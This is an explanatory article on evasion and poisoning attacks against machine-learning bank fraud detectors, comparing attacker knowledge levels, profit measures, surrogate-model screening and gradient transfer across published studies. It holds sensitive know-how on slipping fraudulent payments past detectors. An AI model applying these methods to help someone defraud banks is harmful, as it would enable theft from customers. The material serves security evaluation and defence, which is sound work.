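# What attackers gain from knowing a fraud detector: black-box, gray-box and white-box attacks compared

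## How a deployed fraud detector works and how an attacker's takings are counted

A fraud detector is the system a bank or card network uses to block or flag suspicious payments. Most detectors now use machine learning. The bank trains a model on past payments, some of them labelled as frauds, and the model scores each new payment by how suspicious it looks. Criminals adapt to such systems, so security researchers test detectors against simulated attackers whose knowledge of the detector ranges from none to complete. Whether an attacker who knows more also steals more depends on what the detector computes, what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, and how researchers count the takings.

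Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, who worked with the records of a large banking group. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of anonymized bank transfers, one of about 549,000 payments by 53,000 customers and one of about 471,000 payments by 58,000 customers. The records held only legitimate payments, so the researchers added artificial frauds, which they modeled on real ones with the bank's experts.

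### From raw transaction to decision

When a customer sends 900 euros from a banking app, the bank receives a raw transaction: the customer's identifier, the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and country, and some details of the internet connection. The bank can tell little from this alone, since 900 euros is ordinary for one customer and unheard of for another. The detector therefore computes aggregated features from the new payment and the customer's earlier ones. In the Milan study these were mostly counts, sums, means and standard deviations over windows of an hour, a day, seven days and thirty days. The detector computed them over all the customer's payments, and repeated many of them over just the payments to the same recipient or from the same internet address. Yes-or-no flags recorded such things as whether the customer had paid this recipient before. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025)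 describes a financial institution that uses on the order of a hundred features for each transaction, including whether the bank has blocked the cardholder in the past few days.

A model turns the features into a score, usually alongside hand-written rules. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this combination as a system in which a payment goes through only if both the rules and the model accept it. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ant International's live card-payment system, where one platform gathers the features, a second service computes the score, and a third component checks the score against the rules in force and returns a decision, all within 250 milliseconds.

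A bank acts on a payment when its fraud score passes a threshold, which depends largely on how many payments the bank can stop or inspect. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank has the staff to check about 1% of each month's transactions, so they treated the 1% with the highest scores as fraud and let the rest through. Ant International uses a limit of 0.5%. In the first stage of a 2026 trial, when the company's models scored payments without acting on them, the top 0.5% of scores from its older tree-based model contained 7.39% of the payments that later proved risky. For its newest model, the figure was 29.79%. These are the company's own figures, but they show that under a tight limit most frauds can pass even when nobody has attacked the model, which matters for every experiment on evasion.

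Instead of accepting or refusing a payment, a bank can often hold it for a human analyst. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst has reviewed it by then, the transfer settles and the bank cannot reverse it. In one simulated set-up, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Matching the analysts' shifts to the hours when payments arrive cut that share to 2% with the same total working hours. The number of frauds a bank stops therefore depends on its analysts' schedules as well as its model.

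In the last stage, the bank retrains the model on recent payments because customers' habits shift over the months, which statisticians call concept drift. According to *CARTA* (2026), the correct labels typically arrive days after the transaction. Until then, the bank's records list any unnoticed fraud as a legitimate payment.

### Why an attacker cannot set the features freely

This invented example shows how a single transfer changes the aggregated features. A customer has made four payments in the past thirty days: 500 euros twenty days ago, 60 euros ten days ago, 100 euros five days ago and 140 euros two days ago. Someone now sends 900 euros from her account to a recipient she has never paid.

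| Aggregated feature | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in 1 day | 0 | 1 |
| Sum in 1 day | €0 | €900 |
| Payments in 7 days | 2 | 3 |
| Sum in 7 days | €240 | €1,140 |
| Mean in 7 days | €120 | €380 |
| Payments in 30 days | 4 | 5 |
| Sum in 30 days | €800 | €1,700 |
| Mean in 30 days | €200 | €340 |
| Standard deviation in 30 days | €175 | €321 |

One payment has changed nine numbers and set the flag for a new recipient. The numbers also depend on one another. If *n* earlier payments in a window add up to *S*, a new payment of *a* euros brings the count to *n* + 1, the sum to *S* + *a* and the mean to (*S* + *a*)/(*n* + 1). For this customer, the thirty-day sum will be five times the thirty-day mean whatever the amount, so no single transfer can produce a sum of 1,000 euros together with a mean of 340.

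Most attacks on machine learning were developed for image recognition, where an attacker can change each pixel separately. Applied to a bank's fraud detector, the same mathematics produces a set of aggregated features that the detector would accept, and the attacker then has to find a raw transaction that yields them. Carminati and colleagues note that in many cases no such transaction exists, because the linked features contradict one another. Their simulated attackers instead start with possible raw transactions and work out the features that these would produce.

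In the Milan experiments, the attacker fully controls only the amount and time of a transaction. The money has to go to an account that the attacker can draw on. This account is new to the victim, so the new-recipient flag is always on. The choice of time affects which earlier payments fall inside each window, but the attacker can't alter those payments. The first fraud also becomes part of the history that the detector compares the next one with.

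In card payments, detectors also use features that an attacker cannot see. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues split each transaction into a part the fraudster controls, a part he knows but does not control, and a part he does not know, such as the card's earlier use. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that some detectors use the recent frequency of fraud at the shop's payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally cannot look up.

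### The models behind the score

The experiments test attacks on several standard models. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. A support vector machine separates frauds from legitimate payments with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. XGBoost uses gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple weighted units. The 2020 study used a small one, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

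Active learning is a way of training a model in which the system picks payments for analysts to judge and learns from their verdicts. In the Milan version, a neural network trained without fraud labels ranks payments by how unusual they are, analysts review the top of the list, and a random forest trains on their verdicts. The researchers also tested Banksealer, a system in use at the partner bank, which builds a statistical profile of each customer and ranks new payments by their risk of fraud.

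Even before anyone attacks them, these models differ widely in how much fraud they catch. On ordinary artificial frauds, the random forest caught 96.2%, XGBoost 93.6%, the active-learning system 89.7% and the neural network 86.7%. Logistic regression caught only 46.2% and Banksealer 11.5%, though the researchers could not tune Banksealer and had to keep the bank's own settings, which mainly treated payments from abroad as suspicious. Getting past logistic regression is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength, since more than half of the ordinary frauds also got past it.

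Gradient-boosted trees are still "popular in production banking systems" because they are quick to deploy, easy to interpret and good with little data, according to Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026). That company paper promotes a newer technology, the transformer, the architecture behind chatbots, here trained on sequences of payments instead of text. Visa presents it as a supplement to existing fraud models, not a replacement, and reports that its trial version caught more than five times as much fraud by value as a production tree model at the same ratio of false alarms. Mastercard is training its own large model on billions of transactions. At JPMorganChase, a single model for card, bank-transfer and wire data improved card-fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's specialized models, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud*. In Ant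 International's trial, which ran to October 2026, the new model cut the overall loss rate by 37.88% compared with a tree model that the company refits periodically.

The companies measured all of these gains themselves, and none tested the model against an attacker who studies it. The gains do suggest that the published experiments, most of which use trees and hand-built features, represent an older layer of detection to which banks and card networks are adding new ones. The constraint on the attacker probably still applies, because a transformer that reads the whole payment history instead of thirty-day sums is still reading the customer's history, not the attacker's.

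### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can target a detector after training or during retraining. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and looks for fraudulent payments that fall on the legitimate side of its threshold. In a poisoning attack, the attacker gets wrongly labelled payments into the data the bank uses for retraining, which shifts the threshold.

In payment fraud, evading a detector can also poison its training data. Many detectors retrain on payments that they have classified as legitimate, so a fraud that evades detection may enter the training data with the wrong label. Carminati and colleagues noted that this could enable further frauds. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a later paper by Paladini, Monti and colleagues from the same university, presents such an attack and studies defences against it. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues doubt that even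 a large group of fraudsters could inject enough payments to matter, given the volume that a production system handles every day. However, they add that a retrained model can give recent data disproportionate weight, in which case fewer payments would be enough.

### What changes when the detector is live

Attackers of image classifiers commonly work by trial and error. They submit altered pictures, see how the model labels each one, and attack only once they have found one that works. But in payments, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues point out, every query is itself an attack, because it is a real fraud. If the detector catches it, the bank may block the card or lock the account, and the attacker has a limited number of both. Using attempts to learn about the detector therefore leaves fewer for payments the attacker already expects to pass.

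The answers an attacker gets are also unreliable. Investigators review suspicious payments and may block a card after its payment has been accepted, so acceptance is weak evidence that the detector classified the payment as legitimate. Automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a given card. The bank also retrains the detector, so a pattern that worked last month may fail this month. The 2023 paper argues that scarce cards and late feedback slow attackers down enough for retraining to matter, while the 2025 paper grants that retraining may come too late to stop a fast attack and will then only prevent the attacker from repeating it.

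Analysts at a bank see only the few payments with the highest scores, so a fraud that scores below the threshold does not have to look convincing to a person. Researchers who alter images to fool a classifier, by contrast, usually try to keep the change too small for a person to notice.

### Counting the takings

Experiments on evasion report four measures, which can rank the same attacks differently. In the 2020 study, the attacker plans a fixed number of frauds *F*, each worth *K* euros, against each of *N* victims. He first runs them through his own model, called the surrogate model, and drops those it classifies as fraud. He then submits the remaining *X*ₙ frauds against victim *n*, and *Y*ₙ of them get past the bank's detector.

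- Injection rate: the average over all victims of *X*ₙ/*F*, the share of planned frauds that the attacker submits. A cautious attacker has a low one.
- Evasion rate: the average over all victims of *Y*ₙ/*X*ₙ, the share of submitted frauds that pass.
- Detection rate per victim: the share of victims on whose accounts the detector catches at least one fraud.
- Money stolen: *K* times the sum of all *Y*ₙ, the total value of the frauds that pass.

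Carminati and colleagues' formula for the detection rate, the sum of *X*ₙ − *Y*ₙ divided by *N*, does not match their description of it. The formula would give the average number of caught frauds per victim, which can exceed one. The percentages they report fit the description.

Because the injection and evasion rates are averaged over victims, multiplying them by the number of planned frauds can give the wrong number of successes. Suppose an attacker plans ten frauds against each of two victims. He submits all ten against the first, and five pass. He submits only two against the second, and both pass. The injection rate is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%, and the evasion rate is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. Multiplying the two rates by the twenty planned frauds gives nine successes, but only seven passed. The money stolen is measured separately, and readers cannot reliably calculate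 it from the published rates.

Money stolen is the right figure for a bank that wants to know its exposure. It says less about whether an attack is worth the attacker's while, because it leaves out what he spends. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues observe that every stolen or cloned card comes at a price. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) treats organized fraud as a business in search of a high return, in which each additional account for cashing out is a fresh expense that does not shrink with scale. Knowledge of the detector costs something too, if only because banks guard their data closely. Net profit takes these expenses into account:

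net profit = money stolen − cost of lost accounts − cost of the knowledge

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Attackers A and B each plan 100 frauds of 1,000 euros, spread evenly over 20 accounts. A submits 70, of which 60% pass. The 28 that fail are all on eight accounts, which the bank locks after review. B is more selective and submits only 35, but all of them pass and B loses no accounts. Each locked account costs the attacker 2,000 euros, and the example assumes for now that knowledge of the detector costs nothing.

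| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds submitted, out of 100 planned | 70 | 35 |
| Frauds that pass | 42 | 35 |
| Evasion rate, over all submitted frauds | 60% | 100% |
| Accounts locked, out of 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Money stolen | €42,000 | €35,000 |
| Cost of locked accounts | €16,000 | €0 |
| Net profit before the cost of knowledge | €26,000 | €35,000 |

A steals 7,000 euros more than B, but B's net profit is 9,000 euros higher. If each locked account cost less than 875 euros, A would lead on both measures. A would also have the higher net profit if B could be so selective only because he had bought information about the detector for more than 9,000 euros.

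## What black-box, gray-box and white-box mean for a fraud detector

The information attacker B would buy for 9,000 euros could be a list of features, a copy of the training data or a file of trained parameters. Each would tell him something different about the detector and leave other parts unknown. Security researchers usually sort attackers under three labels. A black-box attacker doesn't know the detector's features, algorithm, parameters or training data. A gray-box attacker knows some of these, in the bank studies mainly the features. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector and can run an exact copy. Researchers apply the same label to attackers who have quite different information, so a result for "the black-box attacker" in one paper may not carry over to another.

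### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

A formula for the detector's decision shows what an attacker would need to know. For a raw transaction *x* from a customer with payment history *H*, the detector passes the aggregated features φ(*x*, *H*) to a model with algorithm *f* and trained parameters *w*:

score = *f*(φ(*x*, *H*); *w*)

To predict the decision with certainty, an attacker has to know every symbol in the formula and the bank's threshold as well.

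The training data do not appear in the formula, but they matter because the bank obtains *w* by fitting the algorithm to them. Someone with the data, the features and the algorithm can fit a close substitute for *w*. The substitute will rarely be identical, because training a random forest involves chance and the result also depends on settings such as the number of trees. The formula also leaves out the retraining schedule, which an attacker can use to know when *w* will change.

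Most papers on fraud detectors take their notation from *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning that draws on taxonomies going back to 2006. It describes the attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data *D*, the feature set *X*, the learning algorithm *f* and the trained parameters *w*. These are enough for an image classifier, whose output depends only on the input image. A bank's detector also uses the customer's earlier payments, so Carminati and colleagues (2020) added the victim history *H*. Paladini and colleagues (2023) changed some of the letters and, because they studied a detector that the bank keeps updating, added the retraining schedule.

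| Component | Biggio and Roli | Carminati and colleagues | Paladini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | D | D | D |
| Features and how the detector computes them | X | X | F |
| Learning algorithm | f | f | A |
| Trained parameters and settings | w | w | w |
| Victim history | – | H | U |
| Retraining schedule | – | – | P |

None of the three schemes has a letter for the threshold or the hand-written rules that usually run beside the model. The threshold could count as one of the settings in *w*, but its exact value under the 2020 study's 1% limit depended on what all the other customers were doing that month.

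Victim history is the component that most clearly separates banking from other fields. The 2020 attackers who lack the bank's full records have one month of the victim's payments. Among customers who make more than five transactions a month, the monthly average is 18, but the number varies widely, with a standard deviation of 28, a median of 11 and a most common value of 6. At the start of an attack, a month of payments covers all the detector's time windows, but the attacker has to estimate features that depend on older payments, such as the customer's overall mean.

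### The levels written as tuples

The two Milan papers represent each level of knowledge as a tuple, a list with one entry for each component. A plain letter stands for full knowledge, a letter with a tilde for partial knowledge, and a letter with a hat for none.

| Level | 2020 study: (D, X, f, w, H) | 2023 study: (F, A, w, D, U, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ, H̃) | (F̂, Â, ŵ, D̂, Ũ, P̂) |
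| Black-box with data | (D, X̂, f̂, ŵ, H) | not included |
| Gray-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ, H̃) | (F, Â, ŵ, D̂, Ũ, P) |
| White-box | (D, X, f, w, H) | (F, A, w, D, U, P) |

The hat over *D* means that the black-box attacker has none of the detector's own training data, but he may still have other data. The black-box attacker of Carminati and colleagues, for example, trains his surrogate model on a banking group's payments from 2012–13 to attack detectors trained on the same group's payments from 2014–15. The researchers assume that he can get these records, and they concede that this is the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy because banks rarely release such data. Paladini and colleagues make the same assumption, with the same caveat.

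An attacker who doesn't know the features has to guess them, and the guess can be partly right. In the 2020 study, the attacker's feature set counts payments over an hour, a day and thirty days, while most of the detectors count them over seven and thirty days and include the recipient's country. Both sets contain the amount, the number of payments in thirty days and the new-recipient flag. He always guesses that the algorithm is a random forest, which is correct for one of the six detectors, though he doesn't know it. Because the hat records what the attacker knows, his surrogate model may resemble the detector more closely than the tuple implies.

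Biggio and Roli had already warned against taking "zero knowledge" literally. Their example is a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Inserting code that never runs will not change the detector's verdict, so an attacker must at least know what kind of behaviour it monitors. They conclude that an attacker's knowledge of the features may be partial but never absent. A hat in their notation therefore means limited knowledge, and their black-box attacker, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), knows a little about each component. The 2020 Milan notation uses the same four symbols for an attacker who knows nothing about any of them.

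Biggio and Roli's gray-box attackers know the features but have neither the training data nor the parameters, so they collect similar data and train their own model. Some also know the algorithm, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), while others have to substitute a different one, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The Milan gray-box attackers are in the second group.

The definitions agree most at the white-box level. To find the worst case, Carminati and colleagues imagine an intern at the bank who has collected all the information. Paladini and colleagues say this level is hardly achievable in reality because of how banks protect their systems.

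### Why the levels do not form a ladder

Black-box with data doesn't fit the order of increasing knowledge that the names black-box, gray-box and white-box suggest. That attacker has the detector's training data and the victim's full record but not the features. The gray-box attacker in the same study has the features but not the training data, and only a month of the victim's history. Because each attacker knows something the other doesn't, they can't be ranked by how much they know.

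One attacker knows at least as much as another only if he knows at least as much about every component. With three grades for each component, the five components of the 2020 study allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the six of the 2023 study allow 3⁶ = 729. Some of these are absurd, since parameters are of little use to an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the features. The combinations form what mathematicians call a lattice. Many pairs can't be ranked, but any two combinations have a smallest one that includes both and a largest one that both include.

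The two attackers in question share only the knowledge of the plain black-box attacker, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ, H̃). Combining what they know gives (D, X, f̂, ŵ, H), an attacker who has the training data, the features and the full history and lacks only the algorithm and its parameters. The 2020 study didn't test this attacker. Comparing this attacker with the white-box attacker would have shown how much the algorithm and parameters help someone who already has everything else.

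The Milan researchers tested four points of one lattice and three of the other, and most of their comparisons change several components at once:

| Comparison | Components that change |
|---|---|
| 2020: black-box to gray-box | Features |
| 2020: black-box to black-box with data | Training data, victim history |
| 2020: black-box with data to white-box | Features, algorithm, parameters |
| 2020: gray-box to white-box | Training data, algorithm, parameters, victim history |
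| 2023: black-box to gray-box | Features, retraining schedule |
| 2023: gray-box to white-box | Training data, algorithm, parameters, victim history |

Only the move from black-box to gray-box in the 2020 study changes only one component of the attacker's knowledge. If the white-box attacker steals more than the gray-box attacker, we can't tell from the study whether the parameters or the longer history made the difference.

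The 2023 comparison between black-box and gray-box is also unclear about what the black-box attacker knows. The tuple gives him no knowledge of the features, yet Paladini and colleagues assume that he builds his aggregated features as the detector does. If they mean exactly the same features, the two attackers differ mainly in what they know about retraining. The gray-box attacker knows the schedule, while the black-box attacker assumes an update every two weeks and guesses how much less weight the bank gives to older payments.

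Knowledge may also be useless against a particular target. Carminati and colleagues ran no gray-box attack on the partner bank's Banksealer, because its features were so specialized that an attacker would have to re-engineer them before feeding them to a random forest. They reasoned that a gray-box attacker would fall back on the black-box attack, despite knowing more about the detector.

### The same label on different attackers

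Even before the bank studies, papers used "black-box" for different levels of knowledge. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) cites two earlier "black-box" attacks, one in which the attacker knows the complete set of features and another in which he has only the raw data from which the target computes them. Suciu and colleagues proposed describing every attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: the features he can read, the algorithm he uses, the training instances he holds, and his leverage, meaning the features he can change. An attacker may know any subset of the features, so this knowledge is a matter of degree. That suits the security industry, where, according to Suciu and colleagues, companies keep features secret more often than algorithms. When they restricted attackers along several dimensions instead of one, an existing evasion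 attack worked less well than earlier tests had suggested.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses all three labels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings, and the definition also covers attackers who know which defences the system uses. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and sometimes none. Gray-box covers everyone in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, and one who knows the features and has data distributed like the training data. NIST adds that knowing the features matters particularly in fields such as finance, where systems compute features before training a model.

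One of these examples fits badly with the decision formula. An attacker who knows the features, the algorithm and the parameters can calculate the score of any payment for any customer whose history he has. If the bank never retrains the detector, he doesn't need the training data and can do whatever a white-box attacker can, but NIST would still call him gray-box. In their 2023 paper on fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues define white-box attackers by their knowledge of the model's structure and weights, so they would put him in that group. They add that the division into white and black "may occasionally be misleading", because an attacker may know the structure without the weights, or part of the training data without the model.

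Two more studies of payment fraud use the labels even more loosely. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict which customers of an online shopping platform a detector protects worst. The attacker, whom the paper calls gray-box, knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. The paper writes his knowledge as (D̂, X, f, ŵ), where hats mark partial knowledge. He also sees the victims' payments, but the tuple omits this because the researchers list it among his capabilities.

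The experiments by Doytshman and colleagues don't quite match the tuple. The attacked detector is either a one-class support vector machine or a local outlier factor model, which looks for payments with few close neighbours. The surrogate is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sequences of payments. All three models look for anomalies without using fraud labels, so the attacker arguably knows the general kind of model. But in Biggio and Roli's terms he is using a substitute algorithm, so he is closer to the Milan gray-box attacker than his tuple implies.

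In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues distinguish features knowledge from data knowledge. Features knowledge means knowing how the detector builds its features, for example that it adds up a card's payments over some period. Data knowledge means knowing the values of those features for a given card. Their attacker may have features knowledge and a general idea of the model. He lacks data knowledge, because that would require the past payments of both the card and the shop's terminal, and he does not know the trained weights, which change over time. The researchers class their attack as black-box because it does not require knowing the target classifier, but an attacker who used everything they allow him would be gray-box by NIST's definition.

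| Attacker and label | Payment data for training | Features | Algorithm | Victim history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues: black-box | Older set from the same banking group | Unknown, guesses a set | Unknown, uses a random forest | One month |
| Carminati and colleagues: black-box with data | The detector's own training data | Unknown, guesses a set | Unknown, uses a random forest | Full |
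| Paladini and colleagues: black-box | A different set of bank transfers | Unknown according to the tuple | Unknown, tries several and keeps the best | Partial |
| Lunghi and colleagues, 2025: black-box | None required | May know how the detector builds them | May know its general type | None |
| Carminati and colleagues: gray-box | Older set from the same banking group | Known | Unknown, uses a random forest | One month |
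| Paladini and colleagues: gray-box | A different set of bank transfers | Known | Unknown, tries several and keeps the best | Partial |
| Doytshman and colleagues: gray-box | Collected from a similar source | Known | General kind known | Observes the victims' payments |

None of these attackers knows the trained parameters, but the black-box rows have little else in common. The black-box attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* may know more about the detector than the Milan one does, but knows far less about the customer and has no bank records. These two are as hard to rank as gray-box and black-box with data. To judge how it would fare against "a black-box attacker", a bank first needs to know whether that attacker has half a million of its old payments.

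### Knowledge of the model and access to its answers

An attacker who knows nothing about a model may still be able to query it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, all classed as black-box, and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model before the real attack, how much detail the model returns, and the quality and quantity of his own data. The model may return only the predicted label, the scores of the few most likely labels, or the scores of all labels. Researchers had concentrated on some combinations of these conditions and barely studied others.

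A fraud detector has only two labels, fraud and legitimate. If its scores are probabilities, an attacker who sees one can work out the other, so seeing some scores is equivalent to seeing all of them. The attacker may therefore see the score, only the decision, or nothing, and this limits which attacks are possible. According to the 2023 survey by Lunghi and colleagues, one well-known black-box method needs the model's numerical outputs, several others need only its decisions, and mimicry, in which the attacker imitates normal behaviour, needs neither. A fraudster who learns only whether a payment went through cannot use a method that needs numerical outputs.

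An attacker's access to a model and his knowledge of it can vary independently. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own computer, where he can query it as often as he likes but never see its parameters. A temporary worker on a bank's fraud desk might see the score of every flagged payment without knowing how the model calculates it. A white-box attacker doesn't need to query the bank's detector, because he can query his own copy.

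Definitions of black-box attacks often mix what the attacker knows with whether the attacker can query the system. Biggio and Roli introduce their black-box attacker as someone who can query the system and receive labels or scores. NIST lists query access as an attacker capability, alongside others such as control over the training data, but also includes it in its definition of black-box. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the interfaces that any user has. In payments, anyone can use that interface too, but each query an attacker sends through it is an attempted fraud.

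The Milan tuples have no entry for the detector's answers. In the 2020 study the attacker tests on the surrogate model. In the 2023 study the bank's decision affects what he does next, because he keeps defrauding a victim until the detector catches a payment and the bank protects the account. He therefore learns only the decision, once per fraud, at all three levels of knowledge.

More detailed answers do not guarantee a better attack in an experiment. Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack then known for an attacker who sees only the top few scores, and it still did worse than existing attacks that use just the label. An attacker who sees the scores can always ignore them and use the label, so the label attacks did better because researchers had put more work into them. Experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge call for the same caution, because each one measures a particular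 way of using the information, which may be far from the best one.

### Hard cases for the definitions

A data scientist leaves the bank with a full copy of its fraud detector and attacks it a year later. He had white-box knowledge on the day he left, and he still has it if the bank has neither retrained the model nor changed anything else. If the bank retrains every two weeks, his copy is about 26 versions old, though the feature list has probably changed less than the parameters. His tuple in the 2020 notation would then be (D̃, X, f, w̃, H̃), which makes him a gray-box attacker. He knows more than the Milan gray-box attacker about three components and the same amount about the other two.

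Both attackers get a tilde for victim history, which is misleading because their data differ in age. The Milan attacker has the victim's payments from the past month, while the insider has payments from a year ago, none of which falls inside a thirty-day window. The notation marks how much an attacker knows but not how old that knowledge is. The 2023 tuple includes the retraining schedule but doesn't date the other components either.

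A thief may have the detector's feature list but no customer history. He knows that the detector adds up each customer's payments over thirty days. He wants to send 900 euros from the account of the customer in the earlier example, so the detector will calculate a sum of *S* + 900. He doesn't know that *S* is 800, so he can't calculate the sum, the mean or the standard deviation. He can fill in only the features that depend on the payment itself, such as its amount and time.

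The thief's tuple is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ, Ĥ), and knowing the features is enough to make him a gray-box attacker. The Milan black-box attacker, who has a month of history but no feature list, may be better able to judge whether 900 euros would look unusual. The thief also has no payments on which to train a surrogate model, while the Milan attackers have hundreds of thousands, yet the notation for both is D̂. Suciu and colleagues would catch part of this, since their questionnaire for designing experiments covers both which features the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker can obtain their exact values.

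An honest customer on holiday finds that her bank declines her card in one country but accepts it across the border. She concludes that the bank has a rule against payments from the first country. She may be wrong, because the model could have flagged those payments for another reason. If she is right, she knows a part of the decision system that none of the five components describes, because the rule is not part of the model.

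She started with no knowledge and used only the interface open to every cardholder, so she is a black-box attacker by NIST's definition. Now that she knows part of the system, she also fits the description of a gray-box attacker. The same would be true of any attacker who learns from the detector's answers, and the label would depend on when the researcher assessed what the attacker knew. An evaluator can avoid this by recording what the attacker knows before the first payment and listing the answers received afterwards separately.

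## How attackers manage without inside knowledge

An attacker who can't see inside the detector still has three ways to look for frauds it will accept. If he has other payment records, he can train a surrogate model on them and test his frauds on that model. If he has a sample of normal payments, he can imitate them. He can also submit frauds and learn from the ones that pass, though this uses up cards.

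### Screening frauds with a surrogate model

In 2020, Carminati and colleagues designed a two-phase attack. In the first phase, the simulated attacker computes aggregated features from a set of old payments and trains a random forest to separate frauds from legitimate payments. In the second, he draws up candidate frauds for one victim, combines each with the victim's earlier payments to compute its features, and runs those through the forest. He discards the candidates that the forest classifies as fraud and submits the others. He doesn't work out how to change a discarded payment so that it would pass.

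Suppose an attacker has 100 candidate frauds, and the bank's detector would pass 40 of them. If he submits them all, his evasion rate is 40%. If he instead submits only those that his surrogate model passes, and it passes 32 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60, then 32 of his 50 payments get through, an evasion rate of 64%. If he had picked 50 candidates at random, about 20 would have got through, which is still 40%. The filter helps only to the extent that the surrogate model and the bank's detector pass the same candidates.

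With a fixed list of candidates, screening can't increase the number of frauds that pass, and in the example that number falls from 40 to 32. But only 18 frauds fail instead of 60, which helps the attacker if he loses an account with each failure. He can also lower the score at which the surrogate model classifies a payment as fraud, so that he submits fewer payments, with less risk that the bank will catch one.

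The attacker needs a set of bank payments for training, an up-to-date view of the victim's payments and balance, and the ability to pay from the victim's account. Carminati and colleagues expect the attack to work better with data from the targeted bank than with another bank's, but their experiments can't confirm this because both datasets came from the same banking group.

The surrogate model in this attack also needs examples of fraud. The researchers' artificial frauds followed the same patterns in both datasets, so the attacker's forest learned from the same kinds of fraud as most of the detectors it imitated. A real attacker would have to guess which frauds the bank's detector was trained on, so the published results probably overstate how closely the attacker's model would match the bank's.

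The requirements can be even harder to meet for card payments. Lunghi and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that if the detector also uses the history of the shop's payment terminal, the attacker would need to control the terminal too.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Researchers call it transfer when an attack prepared on a surrogate model succeeds against the real detector. Screening only requires the two models to agree about a list of candidates, but a gradient attack requires more. It starts from a payment that the surrogate classifies as fraud and changes the features until the classification flips. The gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the fraud score rises as that feature increases. An attacker can calculate it for his own model and change the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. He can't calculate it for the bank's detector, so he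 has to hope that the same change lowers the detector's score too.

Some algebra shows when it will. Write *g*ₛ for the gradient of the surrogate model and *g*_d for the gradient of the detector. The attacker makes a small change of length ε in the direction opposite to *g*ₛ. The detector's score then changes by approximately

−ε × ‖*g*_d‖ × cos θ

where ‖*g*_d‖ is the length of the detector's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients.

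The length ‖*g*_d‖ measures how vulnerable the detector is. If the detector's score hardly responds to small changes in the features, no surrogate model will help the attacker much. The cosine measures how closely the two gradients align. For example, suppose there are two features and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4). If the detector's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, and the attacker achieves 96% of the best reduction possible with a change of that size. If the detector's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is zero, so the surrogate's score falls but the detector's score stays the same.

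The formula holds only for small changes. For larger ones, the surrogate model's complexity also matters. A very flexible surrogate can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its score has many small dips that other models don't share. A gradient attack may settle in one of these dips and fail against other models. A simpler surrogate has fewer dips, but one that is too simple will miss patterns the detector has learned.

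Many banks use random forests and boosted trees, whose scores change in steps as a feature crosses a cut-off. Between the steps the gradient is zero, so the formula doesn't apply to these models directly. An attacker can still build an attack on a model that has a useful gradient and then try it on the trees. Several researchers have measured how often that works.

### How well gradient attacks transfer

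In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Carminati and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nearly everything except the algorithm. They trained a neural network and a random forest on the same features of the same 2012–13 payments. They then used three gradient methods to alter the frauds in that dataset to fool the neural network, and passed the altered frauds to the random forest.

The simplest method fooled the neural network in 99.3% of cases and the random forest in 16.1%. The second, which repeatedly changes the feature that most influences the result, fooled them in 98.2% and 16.1% of cases. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change that flips the classification. It fooled the neural network in only 12% of cases and the forest in 9.3%. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, since even a good forest misses a few ordinary frauds; the one used as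 a detector in the main experiments missed 3.8%.

The attacker had a further advantage in this test. The researchers let him insert aggregated features straight into the bank's system, as only an insider could, and his changes to those features were large. Even so, about five out of six of his altered frauds failed. Screening did much better against a random forest. About 60% of submitted frauds passed in the black-box experiments, even though the surrogate model there had older data and the wrong features. The comparison is loose because the gradient attacks began with frauds from the dataset used to train the forest, while the screening attack began with new candidates. A plausible reason for the difference is that a gradient method exploits any weakness in the surrogate model, including those no other model has, while screening exploits the surrogate's errors far less.

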